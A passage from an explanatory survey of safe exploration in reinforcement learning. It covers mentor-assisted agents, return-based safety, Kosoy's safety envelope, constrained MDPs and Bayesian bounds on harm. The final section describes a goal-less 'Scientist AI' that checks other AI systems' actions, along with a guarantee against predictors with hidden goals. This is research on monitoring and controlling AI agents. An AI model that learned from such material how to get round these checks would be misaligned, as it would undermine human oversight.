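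This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking tends to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, an agent might meet a million random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own safe action chosen by a coin toss. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections contain no question, so it has to guess there and is wrong about 450,000 times. With L = 1, each error can carry an average risk of 0.000025 without violating the assumption, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

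The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension or VC dimension, two standard measures of how many different patterns of answers a class can produce. With the VC dimension, the situations the agent faces must also not be too concentrated in any small region.

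### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. Regret here means the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows at every step.

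The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's actions, asking the mentor at random moments to get feedback. It also asks when the current state is unfamiliar for the action it is about to take, meaning that the state is too far from every earlier state where it asked for this reason and the mentor took that action.

If n numbers describe each state, the agent treats a state as unfamiliar beyond a distance of T^(−1/(n+1)). It makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong predictions, ignoring logarithms and constants. Since it acts without help only in familiar states, each wrong action adds at most L times that distance to the risk. Multiplying this bound by the number of wrong predictions gives a total risk of about L × T^(−1/(2n+2)), which tends to zero as T grows.

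For n = 1, L = 1 and a million steps, this is about 32 errors with a risk of at most 0.001 each, or roughly 3% in total. Plaut and colleagues then show that the regret is at most about T times this kind of risk, because a deviation from the mentor's path can affect every later reward. Both the regret and the number of questions therefore grow at most like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

up to logarithms and other factors. The average regret per step and the rate of asking both tend to zero, but very slowly if n is large. The table ignores everything except this power of T.

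| Numbers describing a state (n) | Share of steps with a question, for T = 1,000,000 | Steps needed before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

A camera image contains far more than 100 numbers, so this guarantee would be useless for an agent that compares raw images. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which arises because the agent may have to ask about every region of an n-dimensional space. They suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

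The number of questions the 2024 algorithm asks grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and its risk of catastrophe relative to the mentor falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)). For n = 1, the newer algorithm asks fewer questions, on the order of T^(3/4) instead of T^(5/6), but its risk falls more slowly, like T^(−1/4) instead of T^(−1/3).

Local generalization also requires a suitable measure of similarity. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the full description of each state, but it must compute these distances perfectly. This amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar situations, which is a major unsolved problem in machine learning. The algorithm also needs a lot of computation, because it has to track a large collection of possible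 mentor policies.

The guarantee does not rule out catastrophe if the mentor eventually causes one, because the agent may do so too and still have low regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

Kosoy's agent can do better than its adviser, whereas the regret bound of Plaut and colleagues only ensures that their agent does nearly as well as its mentor. Their agent, however, needs no list of hypotheses and can handle infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues describe Kosoy's regret bound as growing linearly with the number of states, but her theorem states the bound in terms of the number of hypotheses, and the number of states doesn't appear in it.

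In an earlier experimental approach, the agent asks for help after a mistake instead of before it. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to recognise and avoid states they couldn't leave by themselves, and to request help if they entered one. Their agents learned from less experience and with fewer interventions than existing methods. Asking afterwards works when a person can repair the damage, for example by picking up an object that a robot arm has pushed off a table, but not when the damage is permanent.

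Plaut and colleagues' agents learn only from the mentor's answers, not from their own narrow escapes. The paper suggests studying agents that become more careful after bad but survivable experiences, as a person might after serious food poisoning.

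## Can an agent work out by itself which experiments are safe?

An agent without an adviser can rely only on its prior to judge which actions are safe. If the prior contains no information about this, no method can help, as Plaut and colleagues also illustrate with the Heaven-and-Hell problem. But the agent may not need to know much at the start, because one safe experiment can show that other actions are safe too.

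### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. Its example is a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who at first keeps it low enough that he can switch it off at any moment and it will land safely.

In their formal version, the agent leaves a home state and explores until a recall signal arrives at a random time, then switches to a return policy. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy brings the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over the prior.

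The same return policy has to work under every hypothesis. Suppose one of two doors leads home, with equal probability for each, and the other leads to a dead end. A way home exists under both hypotheses, but the agent doesn't know which door to take, so it gets home with probability only 1/2.

Planning the return in the expected MDP doesn't work either. Suppose the agent has to climb a ledge to get home, the ledge is low enough with probability 0.8, and a failed attempt leaves the agent at the bottom. In the expected MDP, each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, so the agent is certain to get home eventually. But if the ledge is too high, every attempt fails, so the true probability of getting home is 0.8.

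Moldovan and Abbeel prove that restricting the agent to exactly the δ-safe policies is NP-hard. An agent that never leaves home is always safe, so the hard part is checking whether a more useful policy is safe. Their proof encodes a logical formula in one such policy's journey home, so the agent has some chance of returning if and only if the formula is satisfiable. This chance can be tiny, and the prior covers every assignment of the variables.

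The check is also hard when the hypotheses are listed explicitly and δ = 1. To show this, we can take the earlier formula games, put the start of the game one step from home, and replace Heaven with home. Leaving home is then completely safe exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

### A more cautious constraint

Moldovan and Abbeel solve this by planning in the expected MDP and subtracting a penalty for each uncertain step. The penalty is the sum, over all possible next states, of how far each state's true probability is expected to fall below its average, counting cases where it is higher as zero. For the ledge, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. The agent makes 1.25 attempts on average in the expected MDP, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated probability of getting home is 0.6.

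They prove that this estimate is never above the true probability, so a policy that keeps the estimate above δ is δ-safe. But the agent may refuse safe journeys. With δ = 0.7, it would avoid the ledge, even though its real chance of getting home is 0.8.

The estimate makes the computation tractable. The agent solves an ordinary MDP to find the best return policy, then uses a linear program to find the exploration policy that earns the largest bonus while satisfying the constraint. It repeats both calculations after every step.

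Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much each version reduced the entropy of the rover's beliefs about the terrain.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
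|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the expected MDP without the penalty did just as badly, even with δ = 0.98.

The guarantee applies to one plan at a time, so the risk can add up over many plans. Being able to return is also different from avoiding a loss of value. With δ = 1, an agent never crosses a one-way bridge, even if it is certain the reward is higher on the other side.

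Later methods also rely on the agent's ability to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) obtains similar guarantees with less computation in deterministic MDPs by starting from a known safe set and expanding it. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) trains a model to estimate the agent's chance of returning to its starting states, and overrides the agent when the estimate is too low. The trained model can overestimate this chance, unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's method.

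### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy proposed a method that judges actions by long-run value instead of the ability to return. Since checking whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard in general, she looked for a type of learnable prior that a computer can recognise quickly. She calls the method the expanding safety envelope, and it works like this:

1. For each hypothesis, the designer marks some state-action pairs as safe. A marked action must lose no long-run value if that hypothesis is true. Every state must also have at least one marked action that is optimal for a sufficiently patient agent.
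2. The agent chooses at random among the actions that every surviving hypothesis marks as safe. If it reaches a state with no such action, the method has failed.
3. The agent eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. It learns the transition probabilities there and discards the hypotheses that get them wrong.
4. The remaining hypotheses may agree that some further actions are safe. The agent adds these and returns to step 2, until it knows enough to act optimally or can't add anything.

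For example, suppose a path gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and a bridge leads to a place with a reward of 1 per step. The bridge has a platform halfway across, from which the agent can still walk back. There are three hypotheses: the bridge is sound, its far half is rotten, or all of it is rotten. If the agent falls through, it gets a reward of 0 forever.

| Action | Sound | Far half rotten | All rotten |
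|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the path | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Tap the bridge | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Walk to the platform | Safe | Safe | Trap |
| Go on to the far side | Safe | Trap | Trap |

Staying on the path is safe even if the bridge is sound, because the agent can still cross later. At first, the agent can only stay or tap. If the near half sounds hollow, the whole bridge is rotten and the agent stays on the path for good. If it sounds solid, the agent rules out the "all rotten" hypothesis, and walking to the platform is safe under both remaining hypotheses. From there, the agent can see whether the far half is sound, and it either goes on or turns back.

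If the three hypotheses are equally likely, the agent's value tends to (1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.93 as γ tends to 1, the same as if it had known the truth from the start. A Thompson sampler never taps the bridge, for the same reason that it never reads a sign. If it makes a new draw at every step, it still turns back at the platform when the far half is rotten, but it eventually falls when the whole bridge is rotten. Its value tends to (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.63.

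### Why checking the envelope is fast

A computer can check in advance, in polynomial time, whether the method will succeed for a given list of marked hypotheses. Under any one hypothesis, the sets of states where the agent can settle don't overlap in the first round, so there are at most S of them. In later rounds they might overlap, but Kosoy argues that merging the overlapping sets doesn't change the answer. The computer therefore tracks at most S sets per hypothesis in each round, instead of exponentially many histories. The number of rounds is also small, because the agent gains new actions only when it discards a hypothesis, which can happen at most K − 1 times.

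The check avoids NP-hardness because it doesn't search for a good sequence of actions. Consider a formula game with the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ or not x₂". Setting x₁ to true makes both clauses true, so the prior is learnable. But setting x₁ to false is also safe under each hypothesis taken separately, because some value of x₂ still makes that hypothesis's clause true. If the designer marks both settings as safe, the agent sets x₁ to false half the time. When it does, the two hypotheses require opposite values of x₂, so the method fails.

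It would succeed if the designer marked only "x₁ true" in the first step. But finding marks that work for an arbitrary formula means finding an assignment that satisfies it, which is NP-hard. So the method is fast partly because the designer has already decided which actions to mark.

Kosoy gave only a short argument for the polynomial-time check, and she left several questions open:

- She asked what regret bounds hold for priors that pass the check.
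- She asked whether an algorithm can find the most probable set of hypotheses that passes. This would be useful because even a very unlikely hypothesis can forbid an action. She speculated that finding the best set is infeasible but that finding a nearly best one may be possible, and that the answer may depend on the unique games conjecture, an unproven claim about which problems are hard to approximate.
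- She suggested treating very costly but reversible mistakes in the same way as traps. Many regret bounds depend on the worst mistake an agent can recover from, so an agent that avoids such mistakes might have a much better bound.

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) proves guarantees for a similar method. The agent also starts with a small set of safe actions and enlarges it, but it uses analogies between actions instead of a list of hypotheses. For example, a tightrope walker can practise on a rope close to the ground before trying a high one. If he knows the transition probabilities on the low rope to within a total error of 0.02, and those on the high rope differ from them by at most 0.03, he knows the high rope's probabilities to within 0.05.

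The agent makes an optimistic plan but follows it only after establishing that the plan is safe. Until then, it does safe experiments relevant to the plan. With high probability, it never takes a dangerous action, and it falls noticeably short of the best safe policy on only a polynomial number of steps. It needs correct analogies and must know in advance which actions are immediately dangerous. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's agent, it counts an action as safe only if it can get back to where it started, so it never uses a one-way bridge.

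### Planning with a coarser model

The envelope doesn't help with unlearnable priors, but Kosoy's later sketch of a "metacognitive agent" is meant to handle them too. The agent can't compute the Bayes-optimal policy, but if its prior is over a finite list of MDPs, it can easily compute the probability of each next observation after any history. It can therefore use the prior as a simulator and look for useful patterns in the simulated world's behavior.

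Kosoy calls a possible pattern of this kind a metahypothesis. For example, a prior might contain thousands of different bridges, and the agent might be safe on all of them as long as it taps before crossing. A small automaton could represent this rule, together with a rough model of what happens to an agent that obeys it. The model can give ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones.

The agent then has two simpler problems to solve, each with its own algorithm. The first algorithm finds a good metahypothesis using the simulator, where mistakes are harmless. The second uses the coarse model to plan and act in the real world, and continues to learn. In the simplest version, the agent finishes the simulations before it starts to act. Kosoy thinks it would be more realistic to do both at once and to simulate from the current posterior. The agent could then use any useful metahypothesis that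 new evidence makes available.

This is still a research proposal. Kosoy says an efficient way to learn metahypotheses "probably" exists if they are simple enough. But the earlier hardness results still apply, so no efficient method can find a useful metahypothesis for every prior unless P = NP.

### Limits on average cost

Many researchers express safety as a limit on costs. In a constrained MDP, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost per episode below a limit.

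*Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) adapts PSRL to this problem. For each MDP it draws, the paper's Safe PSRL algorithm finds the policy that maximises reward minus a multiple of cost. It raises the multiplier when a policy's predicted cost is too high and lowers it when the cost is low enough. To allow for errors, the algorithm uses a stricter cost limit than the real one, by a margin that shrinks as it learns.

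Over K episodes, the expected loss of reward grows like √K, while the expected total of cost minus limit stays below a constant. The agent can still violate the limit many times while learning, because an episode that costs 2 less than the limit cancels out one that costs 2 more. The limit also applies only to expected cost. If the cost is the number of crashes and the limit is 0.01 per episode, an agent can crash 4,000 times in 400,000 episodes without breaking it. The environment resets after each episode, so no damage is permanent.

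Kalagarla and colleagues tested Safe PSRL for 400,000 episodes on a media-streaming problem with a limit on the use of a fast connection. A few early policies broke the limit, but almost all later ones respected it. The theory explains little of this success because, according to the paper's formula, the early phase in which the proof allows for violations lasts about 1.2 million episodes here.

The DOPE algorithm avoids violations with high probability, but it needs to know a safe policy in advance. In the streaming test, it relied on this policy for too long and lost much more reward than Safe PSRL. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) presents an algorithm that also avoids violations in every episode with high probability by falling back on a known safe policy. The number of times it does so grows only logarithmically.

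Other recent algorithms allow limited violations while the agent learns. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent with high probability commits violations only during an initial phase of bounded length. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that finding a good policy that may slightly exceed the limit takes about as many episodes as learning without a constraint. If the final policy must never exceed the limit, the bound on the number of episodes is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², where H is the episode length and ζ measures how far below the limit a policy can stay. For H = 10 and ζ = 1, the factor is 100.

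Posterior sampling also works in constrained MDPs without episodes. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a practical algorithm with near-optimal Bayesian regret. A sampled MDP might have no policy that meets the limit, even if the true MDP does. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) deals with this problem by assuming that some policy meets the limit by some margin.

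### Bounding the probability of harm

A system can check each proposed action and reject those that are too dangerous, instead of planning safely. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the posterior to derive an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

Suppose three hypotheses have posterior weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and under which an action has a 0.1%, 2% and 90% chance of causing harm, respectively. The weighted average is about 1.2%, but if the third hypothesis is true, the risk is 90%.

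Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses from highest weight to lowest and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. They estimate the risk as the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis they keep. With α = 0.05, they keep the first two hypotheses and the estimate is 2%, but lowering α to 0.004 adds the third, which raises the estimate to 90%.

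They prove that if α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the estimate for any action. This holds because the true hypothesis's weight is unlikely to fall far below its initial value, as in Cohen and Hutter's theorem about pessimistic agents. If that initial weight was 0.1 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.005, so the right estimate in the example is 90%.

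The theorem requires the prior to include the true hypothesis and the designer to know a lower limit on that hypothesis's weight. If this limit is tiny, hypotheses with almost no weight can block an action, so the system may reject nearly every action.

For an explicit list of K hypotheses, the computation is easy because the agent only has to sort K weights and compare K probabilities of harm. For larger classes of hypotheses, Bengio and colleagues say finding the set to keep is much harder than approximating the posterior. They leave open how to correct for errors in these approximations.

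Checking actions one at a time can also let the agent get into a dangerous position. In the two-clause game above, setting x₁ to false does no immediate harm, so a system that checks only for immediate harm allows it and then has to reject both values of x₂.

Bengio and colleagues tested their method on a ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward is too high, with 1,024 possible reward rules. With α close to 0, the system rejected almost every action, so it caused few explosions but earned little reward. It rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as using the weighted average. The theorem guarantees safety with δ = 0.05 only if α is below 0.00005.

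Accurately estimating the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. In the paper's example, 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion together have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

The data may also record harm incorrectly. The hypotheses "this causes harm" and "this causes the sensor to report harm" make the same predictions until someone interferes with the sensor, so earlier data can't distinguish them. If α is small enough, the system very probably keeps both hypotheses. It can then reject the first attempt to interfere with the sensor, provided the true hypothesis counts interference as harm.

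*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a "Scientist AI", which makes predictions but has no goals of its own, to check the actions of other AI systems in this way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior. It proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare and training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

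The guarantee covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. It also measures harm using the posterior's probabilities, not the true ones. If the evidence strongly suggests that a rotten bridge is sound, even a perfect approximation of the posterior will let the agent cross.
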